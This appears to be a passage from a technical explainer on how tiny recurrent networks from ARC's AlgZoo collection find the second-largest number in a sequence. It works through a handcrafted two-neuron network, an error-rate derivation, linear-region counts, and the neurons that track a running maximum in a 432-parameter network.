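# How neural networks find the largest and second-largest number in a sequence

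## The task, the networks and a textbook algorithm for comparison

The *argmax* of a sequence of numbers is the position of its largest number, and the *second argmax* is the position of its second-largest. Positions start at 0. In the list (0.4, 1.3, −0.2), the largest number is 1.3, so the argmax is 1. The second-largest is 0.4, so the second argmax is 0. The *maximum* is the value 1.3 itself. A procedure can compute the maximum without recording its position, and much of the difficulty of these tasks for a neural network comes from needing the position and not only the value.

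A small neural network can learn either task from examples. Training produces a set of weights but no description of the procedure they carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to supply one. Argmax and second argmax are good test cases for it because people already know correct algorithms for both, and because the networks are small enough that a person can, in principle, look at every weight.

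### The one-pass algorithm

A conventional program can find the two largest numbers by reading the list once. It keeps track of the largest number so far (the leader), the second-largest so far (the runner-up), and both of their positions. Each new number falls into one of three cases.

- If it exceeds the leader, the old leader becomes the runner-up, taking its position along, and the new number becomes the leader.
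- If it exceeds the runner-up but not the leader, it replaces the runner-up.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

On the list (0.4, 1.3, −0.2, 0.9, 1.7) the program runs as follows.

| Position | Number read | Case | Leader afterwards | Runner-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | start | 0.4 at position 0 | none |
| 1 | 1.3 | new leader | 1.3 at position 1 | 0.4 at position 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | neither | 1.3 at position 1 | 0.4 at position 0 |
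| 3 | 0.9 | new runner-up | 1.3 at position 1 | 0.9 at position 3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | new leader | 1.7 at position 4 | 1.3 at position 1 |

The second argmax is 1. The last row shows why this task is harder than the argmax. A program that computes only the argmax can discard 1.3 and its position as soon as 1.7 arrives. For the second argmax, the position of the displaced leader, 1.3, is the answer, so the program must have stored it. When the numbers come in random order, the second-largest comes before the largest half the time. In those lists it leads until the largest arrives, so a program that discarded displaced leaders would fail on half of all random lists.

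The program needs all four stored items. The beginnings (0.4, 1.3, −0.2, 0.9) and (1.3, 0.4, −0.2, 0.9) have the same leader's value, runner-up's value and runner-up's position, and differ only in the leader's position. If the fifth number is 1.7, the old leader becomes the runner-up, so the correct answers are 1 and 0. A program that hadn't stored the leader's position would get at least one of them wrong. The leader's value determines whether a new 1.5 becomes the leader or the runner-up, and the runner-up's value determines whether a new 0.7 becomes the runner-up or is ignored. The runner-up's position is the answer if the list ends there. To find the argmax, the program needs only the leader's value and position.

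The one-pass program needs up to $2n-3$ comparisons for $n$ numbers, or 17 for a list of ten, which is somewhat more than necessary. OpenDSA, an online textbook on algorithms, describes a two-pass method with the same worst case, which finds the maximum in $n-1$ comparisons, discards it and searches the remaining numbers. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. Klappenecker points out in *Finding the Second Largest Element* that a number that was never compared with the largest cannot be second-largest, so after the tournament only the numbers that lost to the winner are still candidates. This reduces the worst case to $(n-2)+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ comparisons, or 12 for a list of ten, and no algorithm has a better worst case. But the tournament needs the whole list at hand and a record of who beat whom. A network that reads one number at a time has neither, so the one-pass program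 is a fairer benchmark for it.

### The AlgZoo collection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It is a collection of very small trained networks, some of them recurrent networks and others transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights that training adjusts) and fall into four families, one for each algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the second-argmax family.

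The release contributed to a dispute about what interpretability should aim for. Researchers on the pragmatic side look for partial findings that are useful now, while those on the ambitious side want a complete account of how a network works. ARC thinks the ambitious side has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with "partially understanding incredibly complex models". Earlier work had attempted complete accounts of networks trained to balance parentheses, do modular addition or carry out more general group operations. Even so, ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks, by a strict standard that requires deducing an estimate of a network's accuracy from its weights. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it made a serious effort to understand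 has 432, and it did not succeed.

ARC also argues that because large language models can do these tasks easily, fully understanding those models practically requires fully understanding the small networks first. This argument is more convincing about the difficulty of the analysis than about the mechanisms it would find. A method that fails on a network with 432 weights is unlikely to work on one with billions. But a language model may well find the second-largest number in a quite different way, in which case researchers would learn little about it from the mechanism inside a small recurrent network.

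The 432-parameter network predates the rest of the collection. Zihao Chen trained and first analysed it before ARC had standardised its code. The main collection has networks of the same shape from five random seeds, and ARC thinks a good method should work on those as well.

### A recurrent network with three weight matrices

Two sizes fix the shape of a second-argmax network: the number $d$ of neurons in its hidden state, and the length $n$ of the sequences it reads. Three equations then define everything it computes on a sequence $x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1}$:

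$$h_0 = 0$$

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right) \quad \text{for } t = 0,\ldots,n-1$$

$$\text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n$$

The hidden state $h_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, one per neuron, after the network has read $x_0$ to $x_{t-1}$. It starts at zero, $h_1$ depends only on $x_0$, and $h_n$ depends on the whole sequence. At each step, the network multiplies its current state by one matrix, adds a multiple of the incoming number, and applies ReLU to each neuron separately, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last step, the readout matrix $W^{oh}$ turns the final state into $n$ scores, the logits, one for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit, so logits of (0.2, 3.1, −1.0) mean position 1, counting from 0.

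A network has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. $W^{hi}$ has one weight per neuron, $W^{hh}$ has one for every ordered pair of neurons (including each neuron paired with itself), and $W^{oh}$ has one for every combination of position and neuron. The totals for the three networks that ARC discusses are as follows.

| Hidden size $d$ | Length $n$ | $d + d^2 + nd$ | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
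|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 | 32 | 98.5% | 33% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 | 432 | 95.3% | 10% |

The accuracies are for standard Gaussian inputs, where each number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About half the numbers are negative, and exact ties have probability zero. Every position is equally likely to hold the second-largest number, so a network that always gave the same position would be right with probability $1/n$.

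Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, a smooth stand-in for accuracy. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability at the correct position. The loss is therefore large for a confident wrong answer and small for a hesitant right one. ARC also applied a small amount of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

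### What follows from having no bias terms

Unlike most neural networks, these don't add a constant (a bias) to each neuron before applying ReLU. Anyone reading their weights can rely on the consequences of this.

Multiplying the whole sequence by a positive number never changes the network's answer, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every $c > 0$. If all inputs double, $h_1$ doubles, then so does $h_2$, and so on up to $h_n$ and the logits, so the highest logit stays the highest. The task has the same property, since doubling every number in a list doesn't change their order. The softmax probabilities do change, because larger gaps between logits make them more lopsided, so the loss depends on scale.

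Adding a constant to every entry also preserves the order, but it can change the network's answer. Suppose we add a large number $c$ to every entry of a sequence. By the scaling rule, dividing the result by $c$ does not affect the answer, and after the division every entry is very close to 1. Because the logits vary continuously with the input, they must be very close to the logits for the constant sequence (1, 1, …, 1). If one position has the highest logit for that constant sequence, then for any original sequence the network outputs that position once $c$ is large enough. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest logit, and while training can push logits close together, it will hardly ever make them exactly equal. A network can still score well on Gaussian inputs without handling long sequences of nearly equal numbers, because Gaussian inputs scatter around zero and such sequences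 are rare among them.

The scaling rule also limits how the network can represent position. The network uses the same weights at every step, and nothing in its input indicates which step it has reached. With a bias, a neuron could count steps by adding 1 to its value each time, but this network has no biases. Doubling the inputs doubles every neuron's value, so no neuron can hold the value 3 after three steps for every sequence. If a sequence opens with zeros, the hidden state stays at zero until the first nonzero number comes in, as if the network had not yet started.

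So the network cannot copy the one-pass program literally. It could store the two values, since the largest and second-largest numbers double when the inputs double. But it could not store the two positions the same way, because they would have to stay the same under scaling and jump when one number overtakes another, whereas every neuron changes continuously with the input. Scaling the inputs does not change the proportions between neurons, including which neurons are at zero, so the network must record position in those proportions. The fixed length makes this slightly easier, because the network need only preserve how long ago a number came. In a sequence of ten, a number with two others after it must have been at position 7.

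### Taking a maximum with ReLU units

Values are easier, thanks to a one-line identity:

$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

If $a$ is larger, ReLU leaves $a - b$ unchanged, and adding $b$ gives $a$. If $b$ is larger, ReLU gives zero and $b$ remains. With $a = 1.3$ and $b = 0.4$, the right-hand side is $0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3$; with the values swapped, it is $1.3 + 0 = 1.3$.

A feedforward network, which takes all its inputs at once and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, can apply the identity in rounds, like a knockout tournament. Ten numbers become five, then three, two and one, so four hidden layers are enough. For $n$ numbers, $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ are enough. Each pair takes three units, one for $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and two to carry $b$ forward as $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$, and the whole network for ten numbers takes only 31 hidden units.

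Mukherjee and Basu showed that one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, and Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that computing an exact maximum takes at least as many layers as the tournament uses. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) refuted the conjecture with a formula for the maximum of five numbers that needs two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. The formula is half of a signed sum of nine terms, each of which two hidden layers can compute. Whichever of the five numbers is largest, the other contributions to the sum cancel and leave twice that number, so halving the sum gives the maximum.

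Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, have since proved that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs, as well as any other function that a deeper ReLU network can compute. The proof dates only from October 2026, but it is well supported for its age. The paper gives two different arguments, one of them also in a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Tallavarjula and Rastegar proved the theorem around the same time, with a construction similar to one of those two. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gave another proof, also checked in Lean, but it is not independent because it specialises and simplifies the construction of Brunck and colleagues. The theorem depends on fractional weights. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, showed that with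 whole-number weights, two hidden layers can compute twice the maximum of six numbers but not the maximum itself.

Shallow networks may have to be wide. Zimmermann constructs a network whose first layer grows with the square of the number of inputs and whose second layer grows faster than exponentially. For ten numbers, the width formula gives 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. These widths come from one general construction, and nobody has shown that they are necessary. For six numbers, the same formula gives 315,872 units in the second layer, whereas *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) uses 17 units in the first layer and 41 in the second, and does not claim that those widths are optimal either.

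The recurrent networks in AlgZoo have more than enough depth. Unrolled over its steps, the 432-parameter network is a stack of ten ReLU layers, with one new number entering at each. It is constrained by having the same 16 neurons and the same weights in every layer, and by having to output a position. The order of operations in its update rule is also awkward for computing a maximum. The identity $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ requires an addition after the ReLU, but the recurrent update applies ReLU last. A neuron can hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ at the end of a step, but the network can add $b$ only in the next step or in the readout.

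## Two and three numbers: networks small enough to check by hand

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one, so the network only has to find the sign of $x_1 - x_0$. ARC gives a handcrafted network, with weights set by a person, that does this without ever making a mistake. It has the same shape as the trained 10-parameter network. Each row below lists the weights that lead into one neuron or one logit:

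| Weights into | from the new number | from the first neuron | from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Second neuron | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Logit of position 0 | none | +1 | −1 |
| Logit of position 1 | none | −1 | +1 |

We call the first neuron the "plus neuron" because its input weight is +1, and the second the "minus neuron" because its input weight is −1. We use the input (0.5, 1.2) as an example.

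1. The network reads 0.5. The plus neuron becomes ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, and the minus neuron becomes ReLU(−0.5) = 0.
2. The network reads 1.2. The plus neuron receives −0.5 + 0 + 1.2 = 0.7 and keeps it. The minus neuron receives 0.5 − 0 − 1.2 = −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0.
3. The readout turns the final state (0.7, 0) into the logits 0.7 and −0.7. The higher one belongs to position 0, which holds the smaller number, 0.5.

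To see that this works for every pair of numbers, look at the state after the first step. The plus neuron holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and the minus neuron holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. One of them is always zero, and the first minus the second is always $x_0$. A ReLU neuron can't hold a negative number, but a pair of them can hold a number of either sign in this way. The recurrent matrix then recovers $-x_0$ for the plus neuron and $+x_0$ for the minus neuron, and the second input adds $x_1$ to one and subtracts it from the other. The final state is therefore

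$$h_2 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)\big)$$

The readout subtracts the two entries in both orders, which gives the logits $x_1-x_0$ for position 0 and $x_0-x_1$ for position 1. If $x_1$ is larger, only the first logit is positive, so the network outputs position 0. If $x_0$ is larger, the signs swap and the network outputs position 1.

### Rescaling the neurons

Trained weights look much less tidy, partly because training can leave each neuron at an arbitrary scale without changing the algorithm. If we double every weight leading into a neuron, its value doubles both before and after ReLU, because ReLU preserves positive scaling. If we also halve every weight leading out of the neuron, the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before.

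ARC removes this freedom by choosing the scales so that every input weight is +1 or −1, which it calls standardising the network. candle-mi, an open-source interpretability library with code for the AlgZoo networks, spells out the formulas. With $s_j$ for the size of neuron $j$'s original input weight, they are

$$W^{hi}_j \to \frac{W^{hi}_j}{s_j},\qquad W^{hh}_{jk}\to W^{hh}_{jk}\,\frac{s_k}{s_j},\qquad W^{oh}_{ij}\to W^{oh}_{ij}\,s_j$$

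A neuron's weight to itself stays the same because the two factors cancel. Signs also stay the same, since only positive factors pass through ReLU this way. The method needs every input weight to be nonzero, and candle-mi reports an error if one is too close to zero. This matters for the 432-parameter network, where one important neuron has almost no direct input.

An invented example shows how much rescaling can tidy up. Consider a network with these weights:

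$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&6\\0.375&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-2\\-0.5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The scales are 2 and 0.5. Standardising divides the 6 by four and multiplies the 0.375 by four, so both become 1.5, and every readout weight becomes +1 or −1. The two neurons are mirror images of each other, which was hard to see before standardising. On the input (0.5, 0.6), the original network ends in the state (0.7, 0.075) and the standardised one in (0.35, 0.15), but both produce the logits 0.2 and −0.2.

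When ARC standardised its trained 10-parameter network, it found

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}\text{positive}&\text{negative}\\\text{negative}&\text{positive}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $p$ and $s$ lie between 0 and 1 and $q$ and $r$ are at least 1. (The letters are added here for the calculation below.) All the signs agree with the handcrafted network, which has $p=q=r=s=1$. So training found a distorted version of the handcrafted algorithm, in which each neuron inhibits itself by somewhat too little and excites the other by somewhat too much. It remains to work out what the distortion does to the answers.

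### Six linear regions

With two numbers, the network's answer depends only on the sign of the logit of position 1 minus the logit of position 0, which ARC calls $\Delta$. The network answers position 1 when $\Delta$ is positive, so $\Delta$ should be positive when $x_0 > x_1$ and negative when $x_1 > x_0$.

Write $h_+$ and $h_-$ for the final values of the plus and minus neurons. From the signs of the readout weights,

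$$\Delta = v\,h_- - u\,h_+$$

with $u$ and $v$ both positive. The plus neuron lowers $\Delta$ and the minus neuron raises it.

If $x_0$ is positive, the plus neuron stores it and the minus neuron is at zero. At the second step the plus neuron receives $x_1 - p\,x_0$, so it is on when $x_1$ exceeds $p\,x_0$. The minus neuron receives $r\,x_0 - x_1$, so it is on when $x_1$ is below $r\,x_0$. Since $p$ is no larger than $r$, at least one of them is always on, so there are three cases: plus only, minus only or both. If $x_0$ is negative, the minus neuron stores it instead, $q$ and $s$ replace $p$ and $r$, and there are again three cases.

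| First number | Second number | Neurons on at the end | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0>0$ | $x_1 < p\,x_0$ | minus | $v\,(r\,x_0-x_1)$ |
| $x_0>0$ | $p\,x_0 < x_1 < r\,x_0$ | both | $(up+vr)\,x_0-(u+v)\,x_1$ |
| $x_0>0$ | $x_1 > r\,x_0$ | plus | $-u\,(x_1-p\,x_0)$ |
| $x_0<0$ | $x_1 > s\,x_0$ | plus | $-u\,(x_1-q\,x_0)$ |
| $x_0<0$ | $q\,x_0 < x_1 < s\,x_0$ | both | $(uq+vs)\,x_0-(u+v)\,x_1$ |
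| $x_0<0$ | $x_1 < q\,x_0$ | minus | $v\,(s\,x_0-x_1)$ |

Each row describes a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same neurons are on and the network is a linear function. In the plane with axes $x_0$ and $x_1$, the regions are six wedges that meet at the origin. Their edges are rays because the network has no biases.

Four of the wedges are easy to check. When only the plus neuron is on, $\Delta$ is a negative number times a positive one, so the network's answer is position 0. This is correct if $x_1$ is the larger number, which is always true in these wedges. The minus neuron is off only when $x_1$ exceeds $r\,x_0$ for positive $x_0$, or $s\,x_0$ for negative $x_0$. Both thresholds are at least $x_0$, the second because shrinking a negative number brings it closer to zero. The same reasoning covers the two wedges in which only the minus neuron is on. The argument depends only on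 the signs of the weights and on whether each recurrent weight is above or below 1.

ARC's argument is slightly longer because it compares the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ in each of these four wedges. But each comparison amounts to checking again whether one recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1, so ARC's total of about 40 bits for the whole explanation appears to count those four facts twice.

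The remaining two wedges are where the network can go wrong, because they contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, on which the right answer changes. Take the one with positive $x_0$. Both neurons are on, and we can write their values as

$$h_+ = (x_1-x_0) + (1-p)\,x_0,\qquad h_- = (x_0-x_1) + (r-1)\,x_0$$

In the handcrafted network the extra terms vanish. In the trained network both neurons overshoot by a multiple of $x_0$. The readout subtracts one neuron from the other, so the overshoots partly cancel:

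$$\Delta = (u+v)(x_0-x_1) + \big[v(r-1)-u(1-p)\big]\,x_0$$

If the square bracket is zero, $\Delta$ has the right sign throughout the wedge. The wedge with negative $x_0$ gives a second condition, $u(q-1)=v(1-s)$. A network of this type is therefore perfect if it satisfies both equations and the sign and size conditions, even if its recurrent weights aren't all ±1. The invented example above has $p=s=0.5$, $q=r=1.5$ and $u=v=2$, so it satisfies both equations and never makes a mistake either.

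Changing a single weight in that example makes the network wrong on some inputs. If $r$ goes from 1.5 to 1.6, then in the positive wedge $\Delta$ becomes $4(x_0-x_1)+0.2\,x_0$. On the input (0.5, 0.51), this is −0.04 + 0.1 = 0.06, which is positive, so the network answers position 1 although 0.51 is the larger number. On (0.5, 0.6), $\Delta$ is −0.3 and the answer is still right.

Many settings of the weights have the right signs and rough sizes. Training has to find one of them and then tune it until two near-equalities hold. ARC reports that in both wedges the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ agree to about 1 part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$).

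### From the mismatch to an error rate

We can work out how often the network fails from this small mismatch. Suppose the coefficient of $x_0$ is $1+\varepsilon$ times the coefficient of $x_1$, with $\varepsilon = 2^{-11}$. The network's answer changes along the line $x_1 = (1+\varepsilon)\,x_0$ instead of the correct line, $x_1 = x_0$, so the network is wrong on inputs between the two lines.

The correct line is at 45° to the horizontal axis. Raising the slope by a small amount $\varepsilon$ there turns the line through $\varepsilon/2$ radians, because the derivative of $\arctan(m)$, $1/(1+m^2)$, is $\tfrac12$ at $m=1$. So the sliver between the lines has an angle of $2^{-12}$ radians, or about 0.014°. There are two slivers, one for positive and one for negative $x_0$, and together they span $2^{-11}$ radians.

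Two independent standard Gaussian numbers have no preferred direction in the plane. The probability that they fall into a wedge is therefore its angle divided by the full circle, $2\pi$:

$$\text{error rate}\approx\frac{2^{-11}}{2\pi}=\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

ARC reports that this is very close to the error rate it measured by running the network. The figure is a little rough because "1 part in $2^{11}$" is rounded, but computing the coefficients to more digits would give a more exact one. Sampling, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of random inputs to produce more than a handful of errors.

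The derivation also shows that the errors come from near-ties, pairs whose members differ by less than about 0.05% of their size. Training on the cross-entropy loss does little to correct these errors. On a near-tie the two logits are almost equal, so each position gets a probability of about one half and the loss is about $\log 2$ whichever logit is slightly higher.

For the same reason, the error rate depends on both the network and the Gaussian inputs. If both numbers came from a bell curve with mean 100 instead of 0, again with standard deviation 1, they would typically differ by only about 1% of their size, and near-ties would be much more common. With a mismatch of 1 part in $2^{11}$, the network would get about 1 pair in 70 wrong. With a mean of 10,000, it would give the same position almost every time and be right about half the time. This is the failure on shifted inputs that the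 lack of biases makes likely. The handcrafted network does not have this weakness in exact arithmetic, because its two slivers have an angle of zero.

There is therefore a strong case that the 10-parameter network is fully understood. The explanation covers every possible input and predicts both the usual success and the rare errors. The handcrafted network has the same two neurons and ten weights, so the errors must come from imperfect training and not from a limit of the architecture.

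### Three numbers and four neurons

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input, so the second-largest is the median. It is 98.5% accurate, so it gives a wrong answer on about 1 input in 67, roughly 200 times as often as the smaller network.

With three numbers, the geometry is similar but has one more dimension. The inputs are points in space, and the linear regions are cones that meet at the origin. The right answer changes on three planes, $x_0=x_1$, $x_0=x_2$ and $x_1=x_2$, instead of a single line. Crossing any of these planes swaps the median with one of its neighbours. In a region that contains part of the plane $x_0=x_1$, a perfect network would need the logits of positions 0 and 1 to differ by a multiple of $x_0-x_1$. In that difference, the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ would have to sum to zero, as before, and the coefficient of $x_2$ would have to be zero. Each such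 region therefore adds two equations, and there can be several regions along each plane. The trained network has to approximately satisfy more equations with only four neurons, so a higher error rate is unsurprising.

ARC considers this network already too deep for a list of its regions to be an adequate explanation, although one could in principle go through them all here too. ARC uses approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work. George Robinson and Jacob Hilton wrote up the analysis in two sets of notes, *Symmetric RNNs* and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models*. According to ARC, Hilton's notes contain two estimates of the network's accuracy, which need different amounts of computation depending on which of the approximate symmetries they exploit.

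Symmetry can halve the work of checking the two-number network. Suppose that $p=s$ and $q=r$, and that the readout treats the two neurons alike. Changing the sign of both inputs then swaps the values of the plus and minus neurons and changes the sign of $\Delta$. The three wedges with negative $x_0$ are therefore copies of the three with positive $x_0$, so checking three is enough. The task has the same symmetry, because changing the signs of two numbers turns the smaller one into the larger.

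Changing the sign of every number in a list of three reverses their order but leaves the median in the same position. A four-neuron network could reproduce this with two plus–minus pairs that exchange values when the inputs change sign, as long as the exchange leaves its logits unchanged. ARC doesn't specify in its post which symmetries it used, so this is only a natural candidate.

A trained network will have such a symmetry only approximately, which limits the shortcut. If $q$ is 1.50 and $r$ is 1.52, what holds in one region holds only roughly in its mirror image. This difference is harmless in the four wedges that depend only on signs and sizes, but it matters in the wedges that depend on a near-cancellation, because an error rate of 1 in 13,000 comes from a discrepancy far smaller than 0.02. An error rate of 1.5% leaves more room for approximation, but someone still has to show that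 the discrepancies are small enough to ignore.

ARC is less sure that it fully understands the 32-parameter network than the 10-parameter one. Its estimates for the larger network are about as efficient as sampling, while its estimate for the smaller one was far more efficient. The analysis also led to a handcrafted network for three numbers, which ARC credits in part to correspondence with Michael Sklar. The handcrafted network is right 99.99% of the time and makes about 150 times fewer mistakes than the trained one.

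That result is good evidence that ARC found a workable algorithm for the task. It is weaker evidence about how the trained network works, since someone could misread its weights and still design a good network. This is hardly a concern with two numbers, because the six wedges describe the trained weights directly and the argument doesn't rely on the handcrafted network. With three numbers, the claim to understand the trained network depends on how well the approximate symmetries hold.

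### Why checking every region stops working

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off at every step. Once the pattern is fixed, ReLU no longer does anything complicated. It multiplies a neuron's value by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Let $G_t$ be the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros at the step that reads $x_t$. For the two-number network, the logits are then

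$$\text{logits} = W^{oh}G_1W^{hh}G_0W^{hi}\,x_0 + W^{oh}G_1W^{hi}\,x_1$$

which is linear in $x_0$ and $x_1$. For longer sequences the contribution of $x_t$ has the same form, with one more factor of $W^{hh}$ and one more gate matrix for every later step. candle-mi includes a function that carries out this multiplication for any pattern, so a computer can produce the formula for a given region almost instantly.

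The difficulty is the number of patterns. In a network with $d$ neurons that reads $n$ numbers, each neuron can be on or off at each number, so there are at most $2^{dn}$ patterns. The maximum is 16 for the 10-parameter network, 4,096 for the 32-parameter network and $2^{160}$, about $1.5\times10^{48}$, for the 432-parameter network.

Only six of the 16 patterns for two numbers occur in the trained network, whatever the input. At the first step exactly one of its two neurons is on, because one receives $x_0$ and the other $-x_0$, which gives two possibilities. At the second step at least one neuron is on, which gives three possibilities for each of those two.

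A similar argument lowers the limit for the larger networks. Because of the scaling rule, only the sign of the first number matters, so the first step allows at most two patterns. Given that pattern, each neuron switches on or off at a single threshold value of the second number, and $d$ thresholds cut a line into at most $d+1$ pieces. At the third step the thresholds become lines in a plane, and four lines cut a plane into at most 11 pieces. The 32-parameter network therefore has at most $2\times5\times11=110$ patterns. In general, $d$ cuts divide a $t$-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{d}{i}$ pieces, and multiplying these limits over all the steps gives the last column below.

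| Network | On/off places $dn$ | $2^{dn}$ | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 32 parameters | 12 | 4,096 | 110 |
| 432 parameters | 160 | $1.5\times10^{48}$ | $4.4\times10^{31}$ |

For the 32-parameter network, a computer could easily check 110 patterns, and candle-mi's documentation describes even 4,096 as tractable to enumerate. ARC objects to a full list because a long series of separate checks explains little. It would show, region by region, that the network is usually right, without giving a common reason. ARC makes this precise by comparing how much an explanation has to check with how much information the weights contain. At 32 bits per weight, the 432-parameter network takes up 13,824 bits, so a list of even 20,000 regions with one yes-or-no check each would be longer than the network itself.

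A full list may also be physically impossible for the 432-parameter network. At a billion regions per second, listing $4.4\times10^{31}$ regions would take about $10^{15}$ years. The true number could be far smaller, since the sharper limit still allows for patterns that these weights never produce. In the discussion below ARC's post, a reader analysing the network observed that the sequence of active neurons was "quite stable" after a single large input. This suggests that a modest number of patterns might cover some simple kinds of input, but the reader gave no count for Gaussian inputs.

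One could record only the patterns that appear in a random sample, as candle-mi does for the larger networks. A sample of a million inputs contains at most a million patterns, and the common ones will be among them. But nothing would be certain about the patterns the sample missed, and any estimate of how much they matter would also depend on sampling.

Even with a complete list of regions, we would still have to weight each one by how often inputs fall into it. With two numbers, this frequency is the region's angle divided by $2\pi$. With three, it is the fraction of a sphere's area that a cone cuts out, which still has a simple formula if the cone has flat sides. In ten dimensions there is no comparable formula for a general cone, so we would have to approximate each region's probability numerically.

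Some researchers avoid the problem by designing recurrent networks to be easier to analyse. *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (2025) describes a line of work on piecewise-linear and switching models. These models divide the possible states into regions with linear behaviour, to combine the flexibility of nonlinear networks with the convenience of linear ones. Someone who wants to explain an existing network can't do this. For the 432-parameter network, ARC gave up on checking regions and looked instead for individual neurons whose values it could recognise.

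## How the 432-parameter network keeps a running maximum

The 432-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest number in 95.3% of sequences of ten Gaussian numbers. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons hold (neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7). A neuron's number is only its row in the weight matrices, counting from 0. This is the only network of its size that ARC has analysed. ARC thinks the version in the main collection is probably fairly similar, but different neurons could play the same roles there.

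Each neuron has 17 incoming weights, one from the new number and 16 from the previous hidden state. These five neurons are easier to read than the rest because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. After rescaling, the others are approximately +1 or −1:

| Weights into | from the new number | from neuron 2 | from neuron 4 | from neuron 6 | from neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
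| Neuron 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 6 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The weights from the other 12 neurons, which include neuron 1 itself, are all close to zero.

Neuron 2 has almost no direct input, so we can't standardise it in the usual way. Instead, we choose its scale so that the weight from neuron 4 is +1. Rescaling never changes a neuron's weight to itself, so neuron 2's self-weight of +1 and neuron 4's self-weight of −1 are properties of the trained network. Rescaling also preserves the product of the two weights connecting the neurons, which is about −1, because one weight is multiplied by the factor that divides the other. This pattern therefore comes from training, up to the choice of one scale.

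### Neurons 2 and 4

The first two rows of the table involve only neurons 2 and 4 and the new number. These two neurons send values to other neurons but receive almost nothing from them, so we can analyze the pair separately.

Write $z_2$ and $z_4$ for the values of the two neurons before the network reads $x_t$, and add a prime for their values afterwards. If the approximate weights were exact, the update would be

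$$z_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2+z_4),\qquad z_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_t-(z_2+z_4)\big)$$

Let $M_t=\max(0,x_0,\ldots,x_{t-1})$ be the running maximum after $t$ numbers, starting from $M_0=0$. We can prove by induction that $z_2+z_4$ always equals $M_t$.

1. At the start both neurons are at zero, so their sum is $M_0$.
2. Suppose the sum is $M_t$ when $x_t$ arrives. Neuron 2 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_t)$, which is just $M_t$ because $M_t$ is never negative.
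3. Neuron 4 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-M_t)$. By the identity for the maximum of two numbers, this is $\max(x_t,M_t)-M_t$, or $M_{t+1}-M_t$.
4. The new sum is $M_t+(M_{t+1}-M_t)=M_{t+1}$, so the claim also holds after $x_t$.

Neuron 2 therefore holds the running maximum from before the newest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number raised that maximum. If the newest number isn't a new maximum, neuron 4 is zero.

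A sequence that begins 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.9 gives these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

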